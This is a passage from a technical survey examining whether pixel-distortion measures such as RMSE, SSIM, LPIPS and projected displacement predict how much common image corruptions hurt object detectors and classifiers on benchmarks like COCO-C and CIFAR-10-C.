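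Write $P_{c,s}$ for the detector's AP under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For a single corruption, rPC is the average over its five levels divided by the clean score. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, scored as follows:

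| Pictures | Clean AP | mPC | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |

PASCAL's AP uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while the AP for COCO and Cityscapes is averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so PASCAL's clean scores are not comparable with the other two. The relative losses still differ a great deal. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

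For one detector on one collection, rPC and the number of points lost are equivalent measures, and their correlations with RMSE differ only in sign. The two measures can give different results when used to compare detectors. Four versions of Faster R-CNN with different internal networks lose 18.1, 17.6, 17.8 and 17.9 points on COCO-C, but their rPC rises from 50.2% to 56.6% because the clean score rises while the loss barely changes.

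Michaelis and colleagues then compared the PASCAL-C results with the RMSE of each corruption. They found that rPC tended to rise with RMSE (r = 0.45), whereas it would fall if pixel distortion predicted damage to the detector. The correlation between rPC and SSIM was 0.48, which is the expected direction because a higher SSIM means a more similar picture.

They explain that fog and brightness alter the whole picture, and so have a high RMSE, but leave local structure intact. They write that impulse noise changes only a few pixels and has a low RMSE but does drastic harm.

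### How much fifteen points can show

The correlation rests on 15 points, one per corruption. The usual 95% interval is calculated by transforming r to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, and then transforming back. For r = 0.45 and n = 15, it runs from −0.08 to 0.78, and the p-value is about 0.09. This evidence is too weak to conclude that larger pixel changes go with better detection in general. However, the interval's lower end is well above the correlation of −0.5 or −0.7 that a decent proxy would need here.

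Even that understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 15 corruptions as independent draws from a wider population. Three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur, so the effective number of points is smaller than 15.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that SSIM better captures the effect on performance, but the data don't show a meaningfully stronger relation for SSIM. The correlations, 0.45 in size for RMSE and 0.48 for SSIM, correspond to 20% and 23% of the variance, and the interval for SSIM, from −0.04 to 0.80, also includes zero. The case for SSIM rests on the sign of its correlation. Someone who assumed in advance that less distortion means better detection would do somewhat better than chance with SSIM and somewhat worse than chance with RMSE. Whether that difference could be luck depends on how closely the two measures agree across the 15 corruptions. If they were unrelated,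 Williams's test, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, would give a p-value of about 0.01. That would be decent evidence that SSIM is less misleading than RMSE, but not that it is a good predictor.

Each point averages over five severity levels, so the plot compares types of corruption but can't show whether performance falls as a given corruption gets stronger. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports results by level for four newer detectors on COCO, and for most corruptions the score falls steadily as the level rises. The severity level can therefore be a good guide to how much a single corruption hurts detection, even when RMSE fails to rank different corruptions.

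The plot also covers only one detector with one kind of training. Michaelis and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN with extra copies of its training images repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made surface texture a less reliable cue. Its clean score on PASCAL barely changed, from 80.5 to 80.4, but its rPC rose from 60.4% to 69.9%. The corrupted test images were the same both times, so their RMSE was too.

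### Real weather

The explanation of the RMSE result uses fog as its main example, so it matters how artificial the benchmark's fog is. Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on images closer to real conditions but did not compute RMSE for them.

One test used BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather pictures scored 27.8 AP in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, on sets of 725 pictures each. Rain had little effect partly because many of the pictures labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. Darkness lowered the score more, and a detector trained on daytime pictures scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. RMSE cannot be computed for these comparisons because the pictures from different conditions show different streets.

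The other test used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to real street pictures according to how far away each part of the scene is. In the standard model, a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of the light from an object at distance $d$ reaches the camera. The detector scored 36.4 AP in clear air and 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at $\beta$ values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At the densest setting, about 82% of the light gets through from 10 metres away, but only 37% from 50 metres and 14% from 100. A single RMSE for the whole picture averages over nearby cars that stay visible and distant ones that fade out.

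ImageNet-C's fog program overlays a cloudy texture on the image without accounting for distance. Becker and colleagues describe such benchmark fog as a simplified approximation built for controlled stress tests, not for physical realism. The finding that fog has a high RMSE but does little harm therefore applies to that program and may not hold for a camera in real fog.

Training on the repainted pictures helped in all of these tests. Michaelis and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness to artificial corruptions goes together with robustness to natural ones. The gain was large in the densest simulated fog (from 18.7 to 26.2 AP) and small on real photographs of rain, snow and night (0.4 to 1.0 points).

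### COCO-Degradation: what each level does to the pixels

Becker and colleagues took 59 corruption functions from three existing sources without changing their settings. Nineteen come from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 come from software for training image quality measures, and 16 imitate camera faults such as a damaged sensor or a broken data connection. To make COCO-Degradation, they ran each function at its five levels on COCO pictures and recorded the average PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

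The table shows six of the ImageNet-C functions, with PSNR converted to RMSE on the 0–255 scale. The conversion is approximate because it starts from an average PSNR.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 21 | 40 | 58 | 73 | 86 |
| Gaussian noise | 19 | 29 | 41 | 56 | 75 |
| Fog | 51 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 66 |
| Elastic transformation | 49 | 59 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
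| Defocus blur | 15 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Pixelation | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

Clipping at 0 and 255 makes the values in the noise row lower than the settings in the code. The difference is very small at level 1 and largest at level 5 (75 instead of 97).

In this table, the same severity level can mean very different amounts of distortion. Fog at level 1 has twice the RMSE of defocus blur at level 5. RMSE varies fourfold across the brightness levels, while for fog it starts high and hardly changes. These corruptions therefore cannot all be matched by RMSE within their existing settings. Brightness reaches an RMSE of about 40 at level 2 and Gaussian noise does at level 3, but pixelation never reaches half that. The software that accompanies COCO-Degradation can match levels by measured distortion, but Becker and colleagues warn that requests for stronger corruption often return the strongest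 existing setting.

For some corruptions, RMSE falls from one severity level to the next. Frost has an RMSE of about 83 at level 3 and 77 at level 4. Glass blur's RMSE dips slightly at levels 2 and 4, where the ImageNet-C code shuffles pixels in fewer passes than at the level before. The worst case is the elastic transformation, whose RMSE peaks at level 2. The ImageNet-C code can move the image's reference points by up to about 24 pixels at level 1 and 49 at level 2, but by only about 5 at the other three levels. Becker and colleagues advise caution in any comparison that uses the elastic transformation's level numbers alone.

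The elastic transformation creates another problem for detectors, which classifiers don't have, because it moves the objects but leaves the annotated boxes where they were. If an object 100 pixels wide and high shifts 24 pixels sideways, a detector that draws a perfect box around its new position gets an IoU of 76/124, or 0.61, which passes the loosest COCO thresholds but fails the strict ones. If the object shifts 49 pixels, the IoU is 0.34 and the perfect box counts as a mistake at every threshold. The same shift lowers the IoU more for smaller objects. Part of the lost score under this corruption therefore comes from the outdated boxes. RMSE is inflated too, since it compares each pixel with whatever used to be in that place.

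Corruptions with the same name can also do very different damage in different software. "Impulse noise" at level 5 has an RMSE of about 77 in the ImageNet-C functions, but in the set of 24 from the quality-measure software it causes no measurable change at any level. The two versions of Gaussian blur are much closer at level 5, with PSNRs of 20.8 dB and 21.3 dB, but at level 1 the ImageNet-C version has a PSNR of 27.5 dB and the other has no measurable effect.

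Researchers using the same software choose different severity levels. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) ran three detectors on COCO-C at level 1, while *FACTOR* (2026), which presents a method for adapting detectors during use, reports results on PASCAL-C at level 5. For Gaussian noise, the RMSE is about 19 at level 1 and 75 at level 5.

### Detector scores beside the distortion

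Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv10, a fast detector, on all the corruptions, then repeated the test with three other detectors. They present their distortion measurements only as a description, and in their caption they claim just that measured severity helps explain why corruptions with the same level number produce different results. Others could still test whether the measurements predict those results.

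*Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores that allow a direct comparison. They cover each of the 15 corruptions on the 5,000 COCO validation pictures, for Faster R-CNN and for Grounding DINO, a newer detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt. Only the results without adaptation matter here. The scores are probably from level 5, which is the usual setting in this line of work and would explain why Faster R-CNN averages 30.5 on PASCAL-C in the same paper, far below the 48.6 that Michaelis and colleagues found over all five levels.

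| Corruption | RMSE, level 5 | LPIPS, level 5 | Faster R-CNN (AP) | Grounding DINO (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 86 | 0.26 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 75 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Fog | 66 | 0.40 | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Elastic transformation | 32 | 0.40 | 16.5 | 22.5 |
| Defocus blur | 24 | 0.53 | 12.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixelation | 17 | 0.34 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

The rankings by RMSE and by accuracy loss disagree. Pixelation changes the pixels least but leaves both detectors with their lowest scores, while brightness changes them most and is practically tied with fog for the highest scores. Excluding noise, the two rankings are almost exactly reversed. *VLOD-TTA* (2025), which presents another adaptation method, reports a similar pattern. At high severity, an unadapted detector's score on COCO-C approaches zero for both pixelation and the three kinds of noise, although pixelation has less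 than a quarter of the noise's RMSE. A rule that accepted every image with a PSNR above 20 dB would accept pixelation at all five severity levels.

The correlations below cover all 15 corruptions and use the scores from Gao and colleagues and the level-5 distortions from Becker and colleagues. A good distortion measure would have a strongly negative correlation with the score. The PASCAL-C rows rely on the assumption that the corruptions distort PASCAL pictures about as much as COCO pictures, which is reasonable because both collections contain everyday photographs.

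| Detector and pictures | Correlation of score with RMSE | Correlation of score with LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-C | 0.30 | −0.74 |
| Grounding DINO, PASCAL-C | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO-C | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| Grounding DINO, COCO-C | 0.56 | −0.40 |

The correlation with RMSE is in the wrong direction in all four cases, as Michaelis and colleagues found in 2019. This is only a partial replication, since the 15 corruptions are the same and the rows share their distortion values, but it extends the result to a second detector of a different design. The choice of level does not explain the result. Averaging RMSE over all five levels raises the correlation for Faster R-CNN on COCO-C from 0.50 to 0.62.

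The measurements fit only half of the 2019 explanation. Fog and brightness combine large pixel changes with good scores, but impulse noise does not have a low RMSE on COCO. Its RMSE averages about 49 over the five levels, compared with about 41 for all 15 corruptions. The ImageNet-C code replaces 3% of the pixel values at level 1 and 27% at level 5, and it replaces them with black or white, which produces large squared errors. Noise of every kind combines high distortion with low scores, so it shifts the correlation towards what would be expected if RMSE tracked severity.

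The correlation is positive because of the contrast between the weather corruptions and the rest. For Faster R-CNN on COCO-C, leaving out fog and brightness only lowers the correlation from 0.50 to 0.45, but leaving out snow and frost as well lowers it to 0.10. Those four weather corruptions have an average RMSE of about 83 at level 5 and an average score of 30, while the four blurs have an average RMSE of 28 and an average score of 8. Blur removes fine detail that adds little to the pixel error but apparently matters a lot for detection.

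Which corruption is worse also depends on the detector. On PASCAL-C, Faster R-CNN scores 26.0 on pixelation and 11.9 on Gaussian noise, while Grounding DINO scores 10.3 and 31.8. No fixed ranking of corruptions can be right for both detectors, as with the two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training.

### LPIPS does better, with reservations

LPIPS correlations have the expected sign in all four rows of the table, but their strength ranges from respectable to weak. Pixelation largely explains the weak result for Grounding DINO on PASCAL-C. It has the second-lowest LPIPS of the 15 corruptions, at 0.34, but the detector scores far lower on it than on any other.

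Steinhauser and colleagues also found LPIPS the best of the measures they tried. They compared 2,126 driving pictures from the standard KITTI dataset with versions damaged by JPEG compression, compressed by a neural network or rebuilt in a 3D graphics engine. LPIPS had the highest correlation with performance in both object detection and segmentation, while MSE was not sensitive to the amount of compression. They used an unusual reference for performance, the detector's own output on the original picture, so a detector that mistook a bush for a car there must repeat the mistake on the damaged version for full marks. This measures whether the output has changed rather than whether it is accurate, which is reasonable for engineers who want to know if compressed recordings can replace the originals in testing. The test did not include noise or blur.

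The COCO measurements also allow a rough check on classifiers. Across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, RMSE averaged over the five levels has a correlation of 0.06 with ResNet-50's accuracy loss. LPIPS has a correlation of 0.88, or 0.79 without brightness, the easiest corruption. The exact values are unreliable because the distortions were measured on COCO images and the losses on ImageNet images, but the gap is too wide to come from that alone. It is also not very surprising, because LPIPS contains an ImageNet classifier. The difference between ResNet-50 and the detectors fits this explanation, since LPIPS seems to track performance loss better the closer the tested model is to the network inside LPIPS.

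### The SSIM values for noise and blur look wrong

The 2019 SSIM result can't be tested in the same way with the published numbers. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so higher values mean more damage. For the ImageNet-C functions, they give 0.067 for Gaussian noise at level 5 and 0.304 for brightness, which would mean that noise with an RMSE of 75 barely affects the structure of a picture.

These values are inconsistent with the formula for SSIM. In a fairly busy window with a standard deviation of 40, noise of that size lowers SSIM to about 0.37, so 1 − SSIM should be about 0.63, and higher in smooth areas. The supplement's tables, which cover the other two sets of functions, also cast doubt on the values. For Gaussian blur at level 5, 1 − SSIM is 0.032 in the ImageNet-C set and 0.393 in the set from the quality-measure software, although the PSNR is nearly the same (20.8 and 21.3 dB).

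The column's values are implausibly low for noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression but not for weather and contrast, so the problem isn't a simple error of scale, which would affect every row alike. The strongest brightness change has 0.304 in one set and 0.343 in the other, about what the PSNR values would suggest. This pattern would arise if the program had compared much smaller copies of the images, in which grain and blur average out but a change of brightness remains, though this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the column makes brightness look more than four times as damaging as noise and is no basis for judging SSIM.

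Some entries for the quality-measure software are also odd in PSNR. JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, equivalent to an RMSE of about 241, whereas replacing a typical photograph with solid black gives an RMSE of only about 135. Linear contrast change has an RMSE of about 230 at levels 1, 2 and 4 but less than 10 at levels 3 and 5. Five of the 24 functions, including impulse noise, have no measurable effect at any level. Becker and colleagues attribute this to functions that barely change the image or to metrics at the end of their range.

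*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports that ImageNet-C corruptions generally lower detection scores more than distortions designed for image-quality research. It attributes this to design, since ImageNet-C corruptions aim to disrupt a picture's content, while the quality-research distortions aim to produce visible but plausible flaws. If those distortions came from the same software as the entries above, part of the difference may instead arise because several of them left the pictures unchanged.

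## CIFAR-10: pixel distance within one corruption and across corruptions

The rough check on ResNet-50 combined distortion measured on COCO pictures with accuracy measured on ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues avoid that mismatch by measuring both on CIFAR-10-C. They report the average $L_2$ and LPIPS distances for each of the 15 corruptions at each of the five levels, along with a standard network's error rates on the same pictures.

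### Distances in CIFAR-10-C

A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 pixel values, so an $L_2$ distance on the 0–1 scale becomes an RMSE on the 0–255 scale when multiplied by about 4.6. Some of the averages are:

| Corruption | Level | $L_2$ distance | RMSE, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 12.95 | 60 |
| Fog | 5 | 10.20 | 47 |
| Elastic transformation | 1 | 7.37 | 34 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 5.34 | 25 |
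| Elastic transformation | 5 | 4.76 | 22 |

At level 5, brightness has about 60% more squared error than fog, yet fog causes far more mistakes. Both corruptions lighten the picture, but the fog program also adds a cloudy texture and, at level 5, reduces the contrast of the underlying image to about 40%. The $L_2$ distance combines these changes into a single number.

Gaussian noise is milder in CIFAR-10-C than in ImageNet-C. The public code uses standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.10 for CIFAR-10-C and up to 0.38 for ImageNet-C. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 3,072 pixel values per picture, the expected distance from the clean picture is 0.10 × √3,072 = 5.54. The measured distance is 5.34 because pixel values are clipped at black and white. So noise at its strongest setting is less than half as far from the clean picture as brightness is.

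The distance between the elastically transformed picture and the clean one falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as the level rises. As in ImageNet-C, this happens because the code moves the picture's reference points less at the highest level than at the lowest, here by up to about 1 pixel instead of 2.6. Meanwhile, the local warping starts at zero and gets stronger.

### Correlations over five levels

Kireev and colleagues also calculated how closely each distance measure follows the error rate. For each corruption, they correlated its five distances with its five error rates, then averaged the coefficients over corruptions. This is a reasonable test of whether distance tracks accuracy loss as a given corruption gets stronger, but it can't show whether distance ranks different corruptions correctly, because it never compares corruptions with each other.

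The reason is in the definition of Pearson's coefficient. It stays the same if every distance is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it:

$$r(a+bx,\,y)=r(x,\,y)\qquad\text{for } b>0.$$

Multiplying all five brightness distances by ten would not change the correlation for brightness or the average correlation. This method would give the invented noise and brightening data in the first section a nearly perfect score, although the correlation across all six points is negative.

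High correlations are also easy to get with five points in rising order. The numbers 1 to 5, for example, have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. Any quantity that rises with the level will therefore correlate strongly with error if error also rises, and the level number itself would probably rival both distances. The elastic transformation is the obvious exception for $L_2$, since its distance is lower at level 5 than at level 1. If error rises with the level, as the benchmark's designers intended, the correlation there will tend to be negative.

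Kireev and colleagues compared the two distances because they wanted a better one for adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. They developed a version of this training that limits the alteration by LPIPS. For noise, though, LPIPS cannot improve much on $L_2$. The $L_2$ distance grows in proportion to the noise setting until clipping interferes, and there is a mathematical reason why error should rise with that distance.

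### Noise near a flat boundary

A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Take a correctly labelled picture and suppose that the nearest boundary of its region is flat, at a distance $d$. Let $u$ be the direction that leads straight to the boundary, written as a list of $N$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. Now add a change $\delta$ to the picture. How far it moves the picture towards the boundary is

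$$\langle\delta,u\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i u_i,$$

and the label changes when this exceeds $d$. Movement parallel to the boundary has no effect, however large it is.

For Gaussian noise, each $\delta_i$ is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The weighted sum then also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its variance is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^2 s^2=s^2.$$

So the noise moves the picture towards the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation $s$, regardless of how many pixels there are. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. The error rate over repeated draws of the noise is

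$$P(\text{error})=P(\langle\delta,u\rangle>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right).$$

Here are some values for a 224×224 colour picture at a distance of 0.2 from the boundary, with pixels from 0 to 1 and no clipping:

| Noise per pixel value, $s$ | RMSE, 0–255 scale | Typical length of the noise | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 19.4 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 38.8 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 77.6 | 15.9% |
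| 0.4 | 102 | 155.2 | 30.9% |

At $s = 0.1$, the noise has a length of about 38.8, nearly 200 times the distance to the boundary, but it crosses the boundary only 2.3% of the time. A shift straight toward the boundary reaches it at a length of 0.2, and any slightly longer shift in that direction changes the label every time. A shift of length 0.2 has an RMSE of 0.13 on the 0–255 scale, which is far too small to see.

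RMSE predicts error here because the direction is random. Pictures in a real test set lie at different distances from the boundary, but the error rate for each rises with $s$, so the average rises too. If $u$ is spread over many pixels, the sum is close to a bell curve for almost any noise that is independent across pixels, not just Gaussian noise, so two such kinds of noise with equal RMSE are about equally harmful.

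Fog and brightening change the picture in particular directions, so this argument doesn't cover them. A change of length 38.8 reaches the boundary if its angle to $u$ is below about 89.7 degrees, so it can run almost parallel to the boundary and still cross it. Two corruptions of that length could differ in their angle to $u$ by less than one degree, and only one of them might change the classifier's label for this picture.

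Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation to connect ordinary mistakes in noise with adversarial attacks. Real boundaries are curved, but a theorem about Gaussian noise shows that no boundary with the same error rate keeps mistakes further from the typical noisy picture than a flat one does. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mistake. For $\mu = 2.3\%$ and $s = 0.1$, that distance is 0.2 again. Ford and colleagues also measured distances to the boundary in networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found them close to those calculated for a flat boundary.

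The same formula can be turned into a guarantee. Randomized smoothing is a method that labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the commonest answer. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, above one half, gets that answer, no change to the picture with an $L_2$ length below

$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. This covers every direction, including the worst one, but the price is a small radius. With $s = 0.25$ and $p = 0.999$, $R$ is 0.77, and fog at level 5 in CIFAR-10-C has an average length 13 times that. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing Under Common Corruptions* reports that models certified in this way are vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions, meaning those that vary gradually across the picture, such as changes in weather. That doesn't contradict the certificate. Those corruptions can simply be far too large for it to apply.

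### A noise limit taken from the distance between classes

How much random noise should a classifier be able to withstand? Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, take the answer from the dataset itself. Their measure, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), works as follows:

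1. Find the two pictures with different labels that are closest together. Siedel and colleagues use the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 it is 54/255.
2. Halve it. The result, 27/255 or about 0.106, is the noise limit $\varepsilon_{\min}$.
3. Change every pixel value in the test pictures by its own random amount, drawn evenly from $-\varepsilon_{\min}$ to $\varepsilon_{\min}$.
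4. Compare accuracy on these pictures with accuracy on the clean ones:

$$\text{MSCR}=\frac{\text{accuracy with noise}-\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}.$$

Noise within this limit cannot move a picture more than halfway to a picture with another label. A perfect classifier could therefore label all the noisy pictures correctly, and Siedel and colleagues interpret any loss of accuracy as theoretically avoidable.

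They tested a WideResNet-28-10, a wide variant of ResNet, after training it with different amounts of the same kind of noise. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs for three of the training settings. The RMSE is the noise limit divided by $\sqrt3$, which is the standard deviation of uniform noise, ignoring clipping.

| Noise limit in the test | RMSE, 0–255 scale | Standard training (%) | Trained with noise up to 0.07 (%) | Trained with noise up to 0.15 (%) |
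|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.7 | 88.6 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| 0.03 | 4.4 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 84.1 | 89.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.07 | 10.3 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| 0.106 ($\varepsilon_{\min}$) | 15.6 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| 0.15 | 22.1 | 37.5 | 77.3 | 85.4 |

With standard training, accuracy falls at every step, as the flat-boundary model predicts. At $\varepsilon_{\min}$ it is down by 32.4 points, for an MSCR of −35.4%. The noise in the last row has an $L_2$ length of about 4.8, little more than a third of the length of the strongest brightness change in CIFAR-10-C, yet it lowers accuracy by 54 points.

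Training with noise up to 0.07 raises the MSCR to −0.4% but lowers clean accuracy by three points. Stronger training noise makes the MSCR positive, because the networks are then more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones.

The noise limit $\varepsilon_{\min}$ has a clear meaning, but networks' behaviour doesn't seem to change abruptly there. Siedel and colleagues looked for a sudden drop beyond it and didn't find one, and they conclude that other limits would also work for comparing classifiers. The limit also depends on a single pair of pictures, so one mislabelled near-duplicate could push it almost to zero. Scores aren't comparable between datasets either. An ordinary random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) has an MSCR of −0.13% on a two-dimensional toy problem where the limit is only 0.004, but this doesn't mean it is hundreds of times as robust as the image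 network.

### When accuracy rises with the noise

The last two columns count against even the weakest version of the proxy claim, that more distortion means more accuracy loss within one corruption. For the network trained with noise up to 0.15, accuracy rises with RMSE over the whole tested range, from 82.0% to 85.4%. On the same noisy pictures, the correlation between distortion and accuracy loss would be strongly negative for this network and strongly positive for the one with standard training.

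Siedel and colleagues suggest that this happens because misclassified pictures tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so noise has a good chance of pushing them to the correct side, while correctly classified pictures further away stay on the correct side. That may contribute, but their results fit another explanation better. Each of the five networks trained with noise limits of 0.03 or more is most accurate when the test limit equals its training limit. The boundary mechanism would not obviously produce that pattern.

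Kireev and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call sigma-overfitting. A network trained on Gaussian noise with a single standard deviation can become too specialised in that noise level, and they found that this substantially lowers its accuracy on common corruptions. In their experiments, adversarial training did better than such noise training if the size of the alterations was well chosen.

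This makes it risky to use RMSE even for one corruption without knowing how the network was trained. Accuracy should fall again when the noise is stronger than the training level. The network trained with noise up to 0.07 drops from 89.9% to 77.3% when the test noise is about twice as strong. But if a system's usual pictures are noisier or cleaner than its training pictures, the size of the noise alone doesn't indicate whether accuracy will rise or fall.

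### How far noise training carries over

A second study from the same group looks at noise that people can barely see. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, use several definitions of size, all based on the formula

$$\|\delta\|_p=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is the $L_2$ length. As $p$ grows, the largest single change matters more, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives the $L_\infty$ distance used for MSCR. The paper uses $p = 0$ for noise that sets a fixed share of pixel values to black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

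They propose a minimum requirement for robustness, the imperceptible corruption error (iCE). It is the average increase in error over six kinds of faint noise, divided by the error on clean pictures:

$$\text{iCE}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{E_i-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Siedel and colleagues chose these noise sizes by looking at a small sample of corrupted pictures, whereas the limit in MSCR does not come from human judgment. One of the six is noise with an $L_2$ norm of 0.5, which on a CIFAR picture is an RMSE of 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

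A DenseNet with standard training on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset related to CIFAR-10, has an iCE of 12.4%. Its error on clean pictures is 23.2%, so noise that people hardly notice adds about 2.9 percentage points to the error on average. Training with mild $L_2$ noise brings the iCE to zero. A zero iCE is therefore an easy minimum requirement to meet. Failing it is informative, but passing it is little evidence of how a model handles other corruptions.

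The same experiments measure that transfer. Siedel and colleagues report plain error averaged over 19 corruptions (the usual 15 and four extra ones), and again without the four that are noise. Those two averages are enough to work out the error on noise alone, in the third column here:

| Training noise | Clean error (%) | Error on 4 noise corruptions (%) | Error on 15 other corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
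| None | 23.2 | 70.6 | 46.2 |
| $L_2$ length up to 1 | 24.8 | 61.0 | 45.7 |
| $L_2$ length up to 2.5 | 29.0 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| Mixture of $p = 0$, 2 and $\infty$ | 26.0 | 30.2 | 41.8 |

Training on the stronger $L_2$ noise cuts the error on noise by about 24 points but does not reduce the error on the other corruptions. Accuracy loss on those corruptions is misleading here. It shrinks from 23.0 to 17.4 points only because the network makes more mistakes on clean pictures.

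The mixture lowers error by 40 points on noise but by only 4.4 points on the other corruptions. It still does better than $L_2$ noise alone, which fits the finding of Mintun and colleagues that training helps when some of the altered pictures resemble the test corruption, since a mixture is more likely to include such pictures. A network can be very good at withstanding random changes of a given length but poor at withstanding blur or fog, so a test that uses only random noise cannot replace tests with those corruptions.

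### A distance that depends on direction

If length alone isn't enough, a distance measure can also account for direction. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose one such measure, projected displacement (PD), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. PD measures how far a corruption moves a picture towards pictures of something else.

Let $x$ be the clean picture and $\tilde x$ a training picture with a different label. The direction from one to the other is

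$$u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}.$$

Muthukumar and colleagues call this an unsafe direction, because going far enough along it turns the picture into one that deserves another label. For a corruption that adds $\delta$ to the picture, PD is the largest movement along any such direction, relative to half the distance to the other picture:

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2}.$$

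The numerator contains the same quantity $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ as the flat-boundary calculation, and the denominator takes the place of $d$. PD in effect puts a flat boundary halfway between the original picture and each of the others, and measures how close the corruption comes to crossing one. Fading a picture into $\tilde x$ gives a PD of at least 1 when the blend is half and half, and at least 2 when only $\tilde x$ is left. Reversing the sign of a corruption or applying the same change to another picture can change PD but not RMSE.

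On ImageNet, the calculation uses 50 training pictures per class, which gives 49,950 directions for each picture. It needs labelled pictures but no trained network. Muthukumar and colleagues chose the factor of one half by rule of thumb, because nobody knows where the true boundary between "toucan" and "pelican" lies along a given line.

They tested the measure on 150 corruption settings from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, covering 30 types at five levels each. They applied each setting to 5,000 validation pictures. For comparison, they also computed changes that alter the correct label by subtracting one validation picture from another with a different label. A useful measure should give these label-altering changes higher scores than the corruptions.

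The $L_\infty$ distance fails to separate common corruptions from complete changes of picture, because many corruptions are just as large by this measure. It is a fairly weak baseline, since flipping a single pixel from black to white gives the highest possible $L_\infty$ distance. PD could separate the two groups, with most corruptions below the threshold. It did about as well as DreamSim, a distance computed by neural networks and tuned to human judgments of similarity, without using any such judgments.

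Muthukumar and colleagues set out to predict when a corruption changes the correct label, not when a classifier gets it wrong. Random noise barely lines up with the direction to any particular picture, so its PD stays low even at high noise levels. They regard this as a success because people can still recognise the object. But PD seriously underestimates the effect of noise on a classifier with standard training, since noise is among the corruptions that harm such a network most.

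PD also scores weather corruptions higher than noise, and Muthukumar and colleagues describe them as uniformly harder than Gaussian or shot noise at similar levels. ResNet-50, however, loses more accuracy to either kind of noise than to fog, frost or snow. PD could predict those losses only if its directions led to the boundaries that the network has learned. Those directions come from the training images, so PD gives the same score to two networks that learned from those images in different ways.

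## Noise and blur: why equal pixel error does unequal harm

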